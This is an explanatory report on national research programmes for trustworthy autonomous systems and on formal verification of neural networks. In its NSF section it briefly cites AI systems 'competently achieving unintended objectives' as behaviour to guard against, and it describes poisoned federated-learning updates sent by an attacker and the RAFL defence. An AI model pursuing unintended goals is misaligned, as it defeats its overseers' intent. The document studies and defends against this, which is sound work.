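The Verifiability node's exhibit at the showcase was "a unifying framework to quickly and easily verify complex autonomous systems". Such a framework might help with a delivery drone, for example, because its software runs in discrete steps, its position changes continuously, and the people around it are hard to predict. Engineers often describe these parts in different mathematical languages, so a proof about the software may not connect to a proof about the flight. The node had 42 months to work on the problem,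 according to Aarhus University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Verifiability*. The showcase guide includes no proof times or system sizes, so it is not evidence that verification became quick or easy.

The Security node worked on one part of the same problem. Its final report (TAS-S, 2024) describes an extension to the proof tools for TLA+, a specification language that Amazon, Intel and Microsoft use. The tools could already prove statements about whole numbers automatically. Researchers at Lancaster added support for real numbers, which are needed to represent positions and speeds, by translating the statements for Z3, an SMT solver.

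A deliberately simple example shows where the arithmetic comes in. Let p be the drone's distance in metres from the centreline, and suppose the controller always brings it back at a speed proportional to that distance:

dp/dt = −0.5p

The drone starts within 1.2 metres of the line and must never be more than 1.5 metres away. A proof can use the set of positions where |p| ≤ 1.2:

1. The drone starts inside the set.
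2. It cannot leave. At the edge, where p = 1.2, its speed is −0.6 metres per second, which takes it back towards the line. At p = −1.2 the speed is +0.6, again towards the line.
3. No position in the set breaks the rule, because no real number satisfies both |p| ≤ 1.2 and |p| > 1.5.

Such a set is called an inductive invariant. The Lancaster extension lets the tool automatically do the real-number arithmetic in checks like the third one. The set was easy to guess in this example, but finding one is usually the hard part for a real aircraft with wind, momentum and a steering limit. The node therefore also worked on a way to search for barrier certificates, functions whose values separate the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. The search used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, because linear programming is less prone to numerical errors than the usual approach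 and a separate program can check the result.

The example has no neural network. If the drone used one to estimate p from a camera picture and the estimate was wrong by 2 metres, the equation would no longer describe how the drone moves, and the second step would fail.

### Attacks on drones and the case of stability control

Most of the Security node's technical work was about attackers. One project protected federated learning, in which several vehicles train a shared model by exchanging updates to it instead of their raw data. An attacker who controls one drone can send a harmful update that spoils the model for all the others.

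The node's defence, RAFL, looks for updates that differ from the rest. It compares their averages and spread, and passes the updates through a neural network that compresses and then reconstructs them. RAFL removes updates that reconstruct badly. When it combines the remaining updates, it uses their similarity to limit the influence of any harmful ones it missed. TAS-S reports that RAFL achieves better accuracy and efficiency than competing defences. As with any search for outliers, an attacker who keeps harmful updates close to normal ones would be harder to catch.

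Another project generated encryption keys from the way drones fly together. Drones in a swarm share information about their movements that an eavesdropper cannot fully observe, and each can derive the same secret key from it. The researchers tested the idea with information theory, simulation and physical experiments.

The node's social scientists surveyed more than 300 people to test whether trust in autonomous systems depended on factors such as personality, age, education or a tendency to see machines as human. Only experience with automated systems and trust in their makers and regulators correlated significantly with trust in the systems. In a separate survey of 429 members of a National Highways customer panel, only about one in five supported self-driving vehicles on UK roads. Both surveys asked for stated opinions, so they do not show how people would behave once such vehicles were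 common.

Lisa Dorn and Anders af Wåhlberg, psychologists at Cranfield University, produced one of the node's more surprising results, on electronic stability control, a common car feature that helps prevent skids. Published studies had credited it with reducing crashes by between 38% and 77%. Dorn and af Wåhlberg compared US fatal crash data for 1991 to 2021 with the spread of the feature. The relevant types of crash had mostly been declining before the feature was introduced, and declined more slowly afterwards. Some trends were consistent with a real benefit, but a much smaller one than other researchers had projected.

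The study suggests that careful drivers may have bought cars with stability control first, which would make it look more effective than it was. Drivers may also have taken more risks once they had it. National crash trends have many causes, so the study does not show that stability control fails. But it illustrates how a safety feature can do well in early studies and less well once everyone has it, which could also happen with self-driving cars.

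The node's work came closest to frontier AI in a 2024 demonstration. Users described what they valued in ordinary language, and a large language model used this to change the goals of a navigation system, so different ethical ideas led to different routes. The project used the language model as a tool for steering the vehicle and did not set out to make the model itself safe.

### When a system changes after approval

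The Functionality node studied systems whose function changes after deployment, including robot swarms and soft robots. A soft gripper may become more flexible with use and hold objects differently than it did when it was approved, even if its software stays the same. In a swarm, the group's behaviour can change as robots join or leave, so checking one robot is not enough.

*Thanks and goodbye*, the TAS Functionality Node's closing statement, concludes that a system's ability to adapt affects how people must specify, design, verify and regulate it. It lists new approaches to the formal verification of swarms, design guidelines for soft robots, and regulatory frameworks for systems that learn in operation.

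This matches the FAA's view that a system which keeps learning has no fixed version to approve, and extends the problem to systems that change physically. The statement includes no general solution. For the gripper, an engineer could specify a range of flexibility within which the safety evidence holds, and retest or retire the gripper when its flexibility falls outside that range. Such a range is much harder to specify in advance for a system that learns new tasks.

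### What is known about impact

Most evidence of impact comes from the projects themselves. The Security node counted 62 publications with 219 citations by October 2024, an average of 3.5 each. One of its members helped write ISO 39003, an international standard on ethical considerations for autonomous vehicles, published in 2023. The node also lists a spin-out company, Mindgard, which works on AI security and has raised venture capital. The DAISY team contributed to IEEE guidelines on verifying autonomous systems and to a World Health Organization report on regulating AI in health. These are ways for research to have influence, but they do not show how much the research changed any standard or product.

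The main independent evidence is an evaluation of the whole Strategic Priorities Fund, which spent £831 million on 34 programmes. Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF)* (2026) finds that the fund's papers did well:

| Measure | Papers from the fund | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Academic citations, adjusted for field | 1.65 | 1.34 for UK papers |
| Citations in policy documents (UK average = 1) | 1.71 | 1.20 for other UKRI grants |
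| Range of disciplines among authors (world average = 1) | 1.35 | 1.10 for UKRI papers |

We can infer little about TAS from these averages. The fund also paid for research on air pollution, plant diseases and chronic pain, and TAS received about 4% of the money, so it could have done much better or worse than average without noticeably changing the averages. None of the evaluation's eight case studies covers TAS. By April 2025, only five of the fund's programmes had completed their own final impact evaluations, and we found no separate evaluation of TAS.

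### Responsible AI UK

Ramchurn went on to lead Responsible AI UK, which is also based at Southampton. The Herald reported that UKRI gave it £31 million from a £50 million package for AI research. The programme covers AI in general, including systems that only produce text or advice.

Generative AI was part of its work from early on. University of Southampton's *£12million for UK projects to address challenge of rapid AI advances* (2024) announced three projects on generative and other AI in health and social care, law enforcement, and financial services. One project in the programme, AdSoLve, addresses the limitations of large language models in medical and social uses. Another develops ways to involve people in auditing AI for harm. These projects bring the programme closer to the technology that frontier developers build, but they focus on how hospitals, police forces and other organisations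 use it.

The programme's annual report (RAi UK, 2025) lists 157 publications, 103 collaborations, 432 engagement activities and 36 cases of influence on policy. The same data show £1.9 million in further funding, while Ramchurn estimates at least £3 million. About three-quarters of the policy work targeted the UK government and Parliament. The programme also answered consultations on copyright and human rights, and helped write a paper on lessons from TAS and similar European research.

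Its most visible link to frontier AI safety is the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, in which 100 experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviewed the risks of advanced AI and ways to manage them. Researchers from Responsible AI UK contributed, and Ramchurn was a senior adviser. However, Ramchurn focused on the sustainability of AI, so this role is not evidence that the report used the TAS programme's work on verification or security.

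## What did other national programmes add?

France and Germany paid for methods that their manufacturers could use to build AI and argue that it was safe. Australia wanted technology for its armed forces. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) funded university research on safe learning systems, partly with money from philanthropists concerned about advanced AI.

| Programme | Funder | Dates | Money | Aim | Main output |
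|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confiance.ai (France) | France 2030, a state investment plan | 2021–2024 | No figure in its results announcement | Trustworthy AI in critical industrial systems | A development method and a catalogue of tools |
| KI Absicherung (Germany) | Federal economics ministry | July 2019–June 2022 | €41 million budget, €19.2 million from the ministry | A way to argue that AI in self-driving cars is safe | A worked safety argument for pedestrian detection |
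| Trusted Autonomous Systems (Australia) | Department of Defence | From 2018 | A$50 million planned over seven years | Trustworthy machines for military use | Industry-led defence projects |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (United States) | NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | Deadlines in 2023 and 2024 | $20 million planned | Basic research on systems that learn and are safe | University research grants |

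### Confiance.ai and Renault's weld inspector

Thirteen organisations, including Airbus, Renault, Thales and the gas supplier Air Liquide, founded Confiance.ai, a programme that grew to nearly fifty partners. *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024), from IRT SystemX, the research institute that led the programme, describes a method that covers an AI component from early engineering to operation. The accompanying catalogue sorts the programme's tools into nine groups, including data management, robustness, explanation and uncertainty measurement.

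For the taxiing drone from the earlier sections, an engineer might use the data tools to check whether enough of the training images were taken in the late afternoon, and the robustness tools to find out how much blur the network tolerates. DARPA's toolbox had similar functions. In France, however, the companies likely to use the tools also helped build them, and tested them on problems from their own factories and products.

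One of those problems came from Renault, which had an AI system for checking the welds on vehicle frames. Renault had established that the system was feasible, but its quality managers were still reluctant to use it at stations where an operator monitored the welds, especially the critical ones. Programme partners therefore used the tools to evaluate the system's robustness, its explanations and how it could be monitored. This was the first end-to-end evaluation of the method.

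A quality manager would want these checks because the system might work well until someone changes the lighting, or might judge a weld by a clamp that happens to be next to it. The tools were evaluated on a real factory problem, but IRT SystemX gives no error rate for the weld inspector and doesn't report that Renault went on to use it in routine production.

Air Liquide had a more measurable result with a system that counts gas bottles for its inventory. Rain, snow and darkness caused counting errors, so the company used generative AI to remove droplets and snowflakes from the pictures and turn night into day. It then gave the cleaned pictures to the existing counter without retraining it. Precision rose above 98%. If "precision" has its usual technical meaning, more than 98% of the bottles the system counted were really there. The figure doesn't measure how many bottles it missed. That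 hardly matters for a stock count, but a car that used such a tool would also need evidence that the tool never removes a cyclist from the picture.

The Confiance.ai programme ended in September 2024, according to ActuIA's *Confiance.ai a European roadmap for the industrialization of trustworthy AI*. It led to the European Trustworthy AI Association, which is responsible for maintaining and spreading the results, according to IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI*. The association is a non-profit launched in 2025, and its collection of guidelines and open-source tools started with those of Confiance.ai, according to its profile in b2match's *European Trustworthy AI Association*. DARPA's tools portal came with no promise of a similar organisation to maintain its tools. Responsible Ai UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written in partnership with the association, still calls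 the move into mainstream industry a significant challenge.

In 2022 Confiance.ai also signed an agreement with VDE, a German technology organisation, to create a French-German label for responsible AI. Two years later, IRT SystemX still described it as a future label. The institute also listed large language models among subjects for new projects, so they were not yet a main concern of the original programme.

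### Arguing that a pedestrian detector is safe

KI Absicherung (roughly, "safeguarding AI") brought together 24 partners, led by Volkswagen. They included Audi, BMW, Bosch and Confiance.ai co-founder Valeo. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, the project aimed for an industry consensus on how to build a safety argument from evidence. fortiss' *KI Absicherung* describes the test case, a neural network that detects pedestrians for a self-driving car.

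The final report on Valeo's part of the work, by Nagel (2022), in *Schlussbericht KI-Absicherung*, explains how the partners constructed the argument. They started from a dangerous action and worked back to the network:

1. **Dangerous action.** The car fails to brake although a pedestrian is in the zone that is critical at its current speed.
2. **Scenario.** Engineers describe how the detector could cause this, with an underlying weakness, a trigger and the possible consequences. For example, the network may be brittle, and motion blur may make it miss someone.
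3. **Requirement.** They write a requirement that would prevent the scenario, such as a minimum detection rate for images with a given amount of blur.
4. **Evidence.** They test the network against the requirement and attach the result to the argument.

For the last step, Valeo's team compared how well a network performed on clean images and on copies with artificial disturbances: changes in brightness, random noise and local motion blur. The team assessed both a basic network and one made more robust by training on altered images.

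Test results like these rarely settle whether a requirement is met, so Valeo also looked for a way to express how much doubt remained. It chose Dempster–Shafer theory, which gives a range of probabilities in place of a single one. Suppose experts look at the blur tests and assign 0.7 to "the network copes", 0.1 to "it does not cope" and leave 0.2 undecided. The probability that it copes is then between 0.7 and 0.9. For noise, they assign 0.8 and 0.05 and leave 0.15 undecided, which gives a range from 0.8 to 0.95. If safety requires both and the two judgements are independent, the combined range is:

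lower limit = 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

upper limit = 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

The numbers in this example are invented, but Valeo applied the theory to experimental results for two networks. A manager can see from the wide range that much of the doubt comes from missing evidence, which more tests could supply. However, the calculation starts from expert judgements, and it can't correct them if the experts are too optimistic about blur.

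### What the German project learned

The partners originally planned three separate strategies of proof, including one to show that the data were sufficient and another to show that the function worked correctly. By mid-2021, halfway through the project, these looked less promising, so the partners focused instead on particular weaknesses, such as brittleness or unreliable confidence scores. They held workshops in which the developers of a technique worked with a "safety buddy", whose job was to work out what the technique could contribute to the safety argument. For instance, a method that makes a network's decisions easier to inspect supports that argument only if someone can explain which accident it would help to prevent.

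The final safety argument omits one built around a method called Meta LRP, because no experiment had yet shown that the method would work. It also omits the team's first worked example, which was very simplified and covered a monitor rather than the pedestrian detector itself. These omissions make the project more credible, since a diagram of a safety argument can look complete when some of its boxes have no evidence behind them.

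Rare events were a harder problem. At the end of 2020 Valeo's team still did not know how to balance the detector's overall performance against its performance in unusual cases. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, explain where the conflict comes from. Training usually gives every example equal weight, whereas engineers calculate risk as

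risk = exposure × severity

where exposure is how often a situation occurs. If one training image in 10,000 has a child running out from behind a van, a network can ignore it and lose only 0.01% of its accuracy. Engineers can give the image more weight or add more like it, but somebody has to decide how much, and the network may then get worse at ordinary traffic.

Abrecht and colleagues, who work at Bosch, also doubt that anyone can fully specify the operational design domain of a self-driving car. Even one junction has endless combinations of light, weather, clothing and road users, and new ones keep appearing. When electric scooters arrived, many data sets had no examples of them, so a detector would generally have mistaken their riders for pedestrians. This mistake may be harmless until the car predicts that the rider will move at walking pace. The researchers recommend recording data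 in varied real conditions, and the standard they follow requires carmakers to keep monitoring for new risks after release.

Their paper lists 14 such safety concerns, expanding an earlier list of nine. The earlier list is probably from *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), which the economics ministry partly funded through KI Absicherung. Abrecht and colleagues say the idea has inspired ISO PAS 8800, an international specification for AI safety in road vehicles. Fraunhofer IAIS had also said the project would take its results to the committee working on that specification. This is a plausible route from public research to carmakers' practice, though the people who describe the influence also developed the idea.

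Research on pedestrian detection has continued. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* describes another project, which tests its methods in three use cases of increasing complexity.

### Australia's defence research centre

Australia's Trusted Autonomous Systems shares its name with the British programme but had a much narrower purpose. It was the country's first Defence Cooperative Research Centre, a partnership in which companies and universities develop technology for the armed forces. Australian Defence Magazine's *First Defence CRC for Trusted Autonomous Systems formed* lists its first members as BAE Systems Australia, RMIT University, the weapons company DefendTex and the Department of Defence. The defence industry minister, Christopher Pyne, said the A$50 million in funding would deliver "trustworthy smart-machine technologies" for people and machines working in teams.

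The Trusted Autonomous Systems centre also aimed to make Australian industry more competitive and to help it acquire, deploy and maintain autonomous technology. After six years its chief executive, Glen Schafer, said in Defence Connect's *TAS an Australian leader in trusted uncrewed and autonomous systems* that the work had led to significant new military capability. This was his assessment of his own centre, and it did not address safety.

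The funding always had a time limit. According to DST's *Defence CRC*, a government brochure, such centres can run for five to seven years, with one extension of up to three years. Under those terms, a centre that opened in 2018 could run until 2028 at the latest.

### The programme closest to AI safety research

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme had closer ties to people who worry about advanced AI. Its partners were the philanthropic organisations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant, a quarter of the programme's planned budget, as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. The partners could observe the review of proposals, but NSF alone chose the projects.

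The call for proposals, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), had six requirements. A hypothetical proposal for the taxiing drone could have met them like this:

| Requirement | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Describe the learning-enabled components and justify them | A neural network estimates position from camera images, because hand-written rules cope badly with worn markings |
| State in plain English what safety means for the whole system | The drone stays within 1.5 metres of the centreline in at least 999 of 1,000 runs |
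| Explain why this property is critical | Further out, the drone could leave the runway |
| Name the assumptions about the environment | Daylight, dry weather and no runway crossings |
| Provide a technique for establishing how far the property holds | 3,000 random simulated runs without a failure, enough for 95% confidence |
| Validate the technique rigorously | Repeat some of the runs with a small aircraft |

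Under the second requirement, researchers can't prove something about the network alone and ignore the rest of the drone. The fourth requires them to state the limits of the guarantee. NSF also excluded projects that would improve safety only as a side effect of better accuracy. For its larger grants, from just over $800,000 to $1.5 million, it required experiments with an actual learning-enabled system.

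Parts of the call resemble a frontier AI safety agenda. Its examples of unwanted behaviour include "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what frontier developers mean by misaligned goals. It also invited work on inspecting the internal logic of trained models to find behaviour that external tests would miss. However, the call excluded security against attackers, which ruled out much of what developers now do to prevent misuse. DARPA's GARD programme covered some of what the call excluded.

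NSF announced the first 11 projects in October 2023, with $10.9 million in total funding. Only two were mainly about generative AI. Harvard researchers planned mathematically grounded checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT, and a team from UCLA and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign planned to verify and enforce safety constraints on AI that generates sequences. Most of the others dealt more with robots, vehicles and control. For example, University of Virginia researchers proposed to find rare but realistic situations in which self-driving software fails and then improve the software, much as VerifAI had done for the taxiing aircraft.

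NSF made a second round of awards in 2024, and researchers from both rounds met at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) is mainly an agenda for future research, so it gives little idea of what the individual projects achieved. It is more useful on the limits of existing guarantees. For instance, researchers can prove that a network's output stays the same when every pixel changes by a tiny amount, but this does not cover real disturbances such as rain and fog. They also usually have no formula for a property such as "there is a pedestrian in this picture", so they cannot prove anything about it.

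Statistical guarantees, like those from random taxiing runs, are easier to get but can miss rare events. Participants also warned that designing for an exaggerated worst case could make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe. For example, a drone might stop on an active runway at every shadow.

The workshop report argues that governments should pay for this research because companies find it hard to make money from safety. This is reasonable, although the argument's supporters would receive some of the funding. Most of the programme's researchers came from control theory, formal methods and the study of computer-controlled machines, so the organisers also invited specialists in machine learning theory and language models. The participant list includes people from IBM and the software verification company Galois, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

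The call closed after its January 2024 deadline, and NSF now lists the programme as archived. Its larger grants can last up to four years, so some projects from the second round could run until about 2028.

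## Can a neural network be proved safe?

Engineers can prove a neural network safe if it is small enough and they can state exactly what "safe" means. Verifiers, the programs that look for such proofs, now take under two minutes to settle questions about aircraft collision avoidance that could take days in 2017. Researchers have also proved some narrow facts about language models, but nothing as broad as "this model will never help with a cyberattack".

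### One bad input is enough

A neural network is a function f that turns one list of numbers into another. To verify it, engineers choose a set X of inputs and a set Y of safe outputs, and try to prove that

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y.

For the taxiing drone, X could contain every image that differs from a particular photograph by at most 1% in each pixel, and Y every position estimate within half a metre of the truth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that verifiers search for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y. If they show that none exists, the property holds for all of X.

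Many of these networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and passes it on if it is positive. Otherwise it outputs zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The unit is active in the first case and inactive in the second. Once we know which units are active, the network reduces to a linear formula, whose largest value is easy to find. But k units can have up to 2^k combinations of active and inactive states.

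Nobody knows a method that is fast for every ReLU network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit the 2017 paper on Reluplex, an early verifier, with showing that the problem is NP-complete. The proof turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a neural network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". A network can represent a, b and c as inputs between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and this condition as the unit

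ReLU(c − a − b)

which outputs 1 if the condition fails (a and b false, c true) and 0 if it holds. Two more units per variable can compute ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which is zero only if a is exactly 0 or 1 and so rules out half-true answers. The puzzle has a solution if some input makes all these results zero. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and on thousands of scheduling and design problems that computer scientists can translate into it.

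NP-completeness describes the worst case, and real networks are often easier to verify. Guy Katz and four colleagues tried Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, and five outputs score the possible turn advisories. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score. An engineer might want to prove, for example, that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing in.

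With 300 units, each with two cases, there are about 2 × 10^90 combinations, so Reluplex could not check them one by one. It extended a standard method for linear problems and split a unit into its two cases only when necessary. Even so, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original running times ranged from seconds to days and that some runs never finished.

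### A proof by hand

A network with two units is enough to show what verifiers do. Its inputs x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 + h2

Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 3. The method that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which calculates a lower and upper bound at each step. The sum x1 + x2 lies between −2 and 2, so h1 lies between 0 and 2. So does h2, which means y lies between 0 and 4. This range is correct but too wide to prove that y is at most 3.

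The intervals are too wide because they ignore that both units use the same x2. To make h1 equal 2, x2 has to be 1, while h2 only reaches 2 if x2 is −1. Splitting the problem by which units are active removes the slack:

| h1 | h2 | Formula for y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1 | 2 |
| Active | Inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| Inactive | Active | x1 − x2 | 2 |
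| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is 2, so the claim holds. But this took four cases for two units, and ten units could need 1,024.

### Straight lines and fewer cases

CROWN, the method behind the most successful current verifiers, gets tighter bounds by putting a straight line over the bend in each ReLU. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

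In the example l is −2 and u is 2, so ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the bounds for both units gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

and x2 cancels out. This proves the claim without splitting anything. It works because CROWN expresses the bound in terms of the original inputs, so it keeps track of what the two units have in common.

The stronger claim that y is at most 2.5 is also true, but this bound is too loose to prove it. The verifier can then use branch and bound, which splits one unit, calculates new bounds and only splits further where they are still too loose:

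1. **h1 inactive.** Now y = h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which is at most 2. This branch is finished.
2. **h1 active.** Now y ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which can still reach 3, so the verifier splits h2 as well. If h2 is active, y = 2x1, and if it is inactive, y = x1 + x2. Both are at most 2.

The proof needed three final cases instead of four. In a large network, a single good bound can eliminate millions of combinations at once.

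Many units also need no splitting because they are stable, meaning always active or always inactive across the inputs in X. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network to have fewer stable units while computing the same function, and this makes the same property harder to prove. The number of units is therefore only a rough guide to difficulty.

α,β-CROWN combines these ideas. It adjusts the slopes of its lines to make the bounds as tight as possible, and processes thousands of branches in parallel on a graphics processor. Given unlimited time, branch and bound always reaches an answer. Methods that use bounds alone sometimes have to return "unknown", but if the software is correct they never report a proof of something false.

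### When the network steers

Each steering command changes what a drone's camera sees next, so a proof about one output doesn't show that the drone stays on the runway. Reachability analysis starts with the set of all positions and headings the drone might have. The verifier works out every command the network could give for that set, then every position the drone could reach a moment later, and repeats this for each later moment. If none of the resulting sets touches the edge of the runway, the drone is safe for the period covered.

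NNV, from Vanderbilt University, represents these sets as "stars", shapes with a centre, several directions and linear limits on how far the shape extends in each direction. Where a ReLU could be active or inactive, NNV can split the star in two, or save time by using one slightly larger star. Verisig, from the University of Pennsylvania, handles networks with smooth, S-shaped activation functions. It rewrites the network as differential equations like those that describe the vehicle's motion, so an existing reachability tool can analyse both together.

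Small overestimates accumulate, a difficulty known as the wrapping effect. Suppose a square contains all possible combinations of two quantities, and each step of the motion turns it by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the turned square is √2 times as wide as the original. If the verifier keeps only this box and turns it in the next step, the width grows by a factor of √2 again. After eight steps the real square is back where it started, but the verifier's box is 16 times as wide.

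Something similar happens inside deep networks. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's linear bounds with intervals, the final bounds moved by up to 5.64 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one. Stars and other tilted shapes reduce the problem, but they become more complicated at every step, so the tool eventually has to simplify them, which adds error.

An inductive invariant, the kind of set used in the earlier drone proof, avoids long chains of steps because the proof only has to show that the drone cannot leave the set. One benchmark in the 2026 competition contains networks trained to act as such certificates for simple control tasks, in which two to six quantities describe the state. The verifier must check every state within given limits. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 cases and found six of the certificates faulty.

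A camera makes verification harder still, because no formula gives the exact picture at each position on a runway. In the 2021 study of the Cessna controller, researchers trained a second network to generate runway images. Its inputs are the cross-track error, the heading error and two numbers that stand for other variations in the picture. Joining the image generator to the controller gives one network with only four inputs, which a verifier can handle. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so it would not cover pictures containing an aircraft's shadow if the generator never learned to draw one.

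### What verifiers could prove in 2026

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, gives the best overview of the field. In 2026, 13 tools took part. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and most benchmarks have a limit of six hours for all cases combined. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time carries no penalty.

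α,β-CROWN won. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the cases came from a single benchmark with very small networks, all of which it solved. Without that benchmark its share was 91%. The results varied considerably by type of network:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Property | Time per case | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
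|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Appropriate collision-avoidance advice | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Camera-based taxiing controller | 203,000 | Output stays close to a simple linear formula | 15 minutes on average | 60 of 60 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after pixel changes | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
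| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after small pixel changes | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

The largest network in the table has a perfect score, while the transformers, about 2,000 times smaller, have the worst. One reason is that the size of X also matters. Some of the VGG16 cases change a single pixel, whereas the transformer cases change every pixel slightly. The transformer benchmark also excludes cases that a basic method could already prove. Transformers also contain attention, which multiplies numbers that both depend on the input, and straight lines fit such products badly. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues) proposes tighter linear bounds for these products.

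Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. It may be right, but errors would have been hard to detect because the benchmark's designers had also removed nearly all cases with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN had one, in a benchmark built around hidden counterexamples. Verifiers can have bugs, so the organisers eventually want them to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

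Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a real network rounds its results at every step. Near the boundary of Y, this rounding can affect whether a counterexample is valid.

Training a network to be provably robust can make verification easier, but it reduces accuracy. One of the competition's networks correctly classified 84% of test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. α,β-CROWN could prove for 66% of images that the label stayed correct when every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. A network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 classified only 57% correctly, and the provable share fell to 35%.

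Progress from year to year is difficult to measure because the participants vote on which benchmarks to include. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track, compared with 24 benchmarks in 2026. But building a good verifier seems to have become easier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It solved 3,108 cases in the main track without a wrong answer.

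Some of the properties would be useful to engineers outside the competition. For example, Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last, and one property requires the estimate to move in a consistent direction as a sensor reading changes. Seven tools solved all 62 cases.

### How much the programmes paid for

Neural network verification predates Assured Autonomy, since Reluplex appeared in 2017 and the programme's research began in 2018. The programme paid for later work in the field. Collins Aerospace lists new formal verification methods among the technologies its team set out to create. Vanderbilt and Pennsylvania, where researchers built NNV and Verisig, were on the programme's underwater team, so its funding probably supported these tools too.

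The acknowledgements in the 2026 competition report include DARPA's ANSR programme, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, NSF and the German Research Foundation, but do not show which funder supported which tool. Assured Autonomy is not listed. The companies SafeIntelligence and MathWorks paid for the computing.

It is therefore unclear how much the programmes contributed to α,β-CROWN. Its developers come from the University of Illinois, UCLA and three other universities. NSF awarded a Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grant to a team from Illinois and UCLA, but the grant alone doesn't show that NSF funded the verifier.

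### From small networks to language models

Language models are far larger than most networks in the competition, and memory is an early obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that one layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights, before the verifier stores any bounds. Splitting the work between two graphics processors halved the peak memory but made the bounds much looser in deeper networks. Another way of sharing the weights left the bounds unchanged and reduced memory use by 34–39%.

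Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of size by never looking inside the network. The user adds random noise to an input many times, runs a classifier on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer comes up with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then no change to the input smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the safe distance is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The guarantee applies to the majority vote and not to any single run, and it is statistical because the user has to estimate p from samples. Researchers have adapted the approach to text by changing tokens, the words or word fragments that language models process.

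Another option is to prove something about a small network attached to a large one, leaving the large one unverified. For the competition's sentence benchmark, a language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. A network with 128 hidden units then decides, for instance, whether someone is asking if they are talking to a robot. For each sentence, the designers generated rewordings with the same meaning and drew the smallest box around their numbers. The verifier had to show that the small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN proved this in 418 of 1,080 cases and found counterexamples in the other 662. Some of these may be harmless, since a box also contains points that correspond to no sentence.

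In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that parts of a transformer keep doing the same thing when the input changes slightly. They worked directly on transformers, from a toy model with 1,218 parameters up to versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Other researchers had found two attention heads in GPT-2 that detect repeated names. When Zhang and colleagues allowed small changes to the numbers representing each word, they could certify that one head kept its main focus in all 60 test sentences, but they could certify this for the other head in only one sentence. Looking at the original sentences alone would not have revealed this difference.

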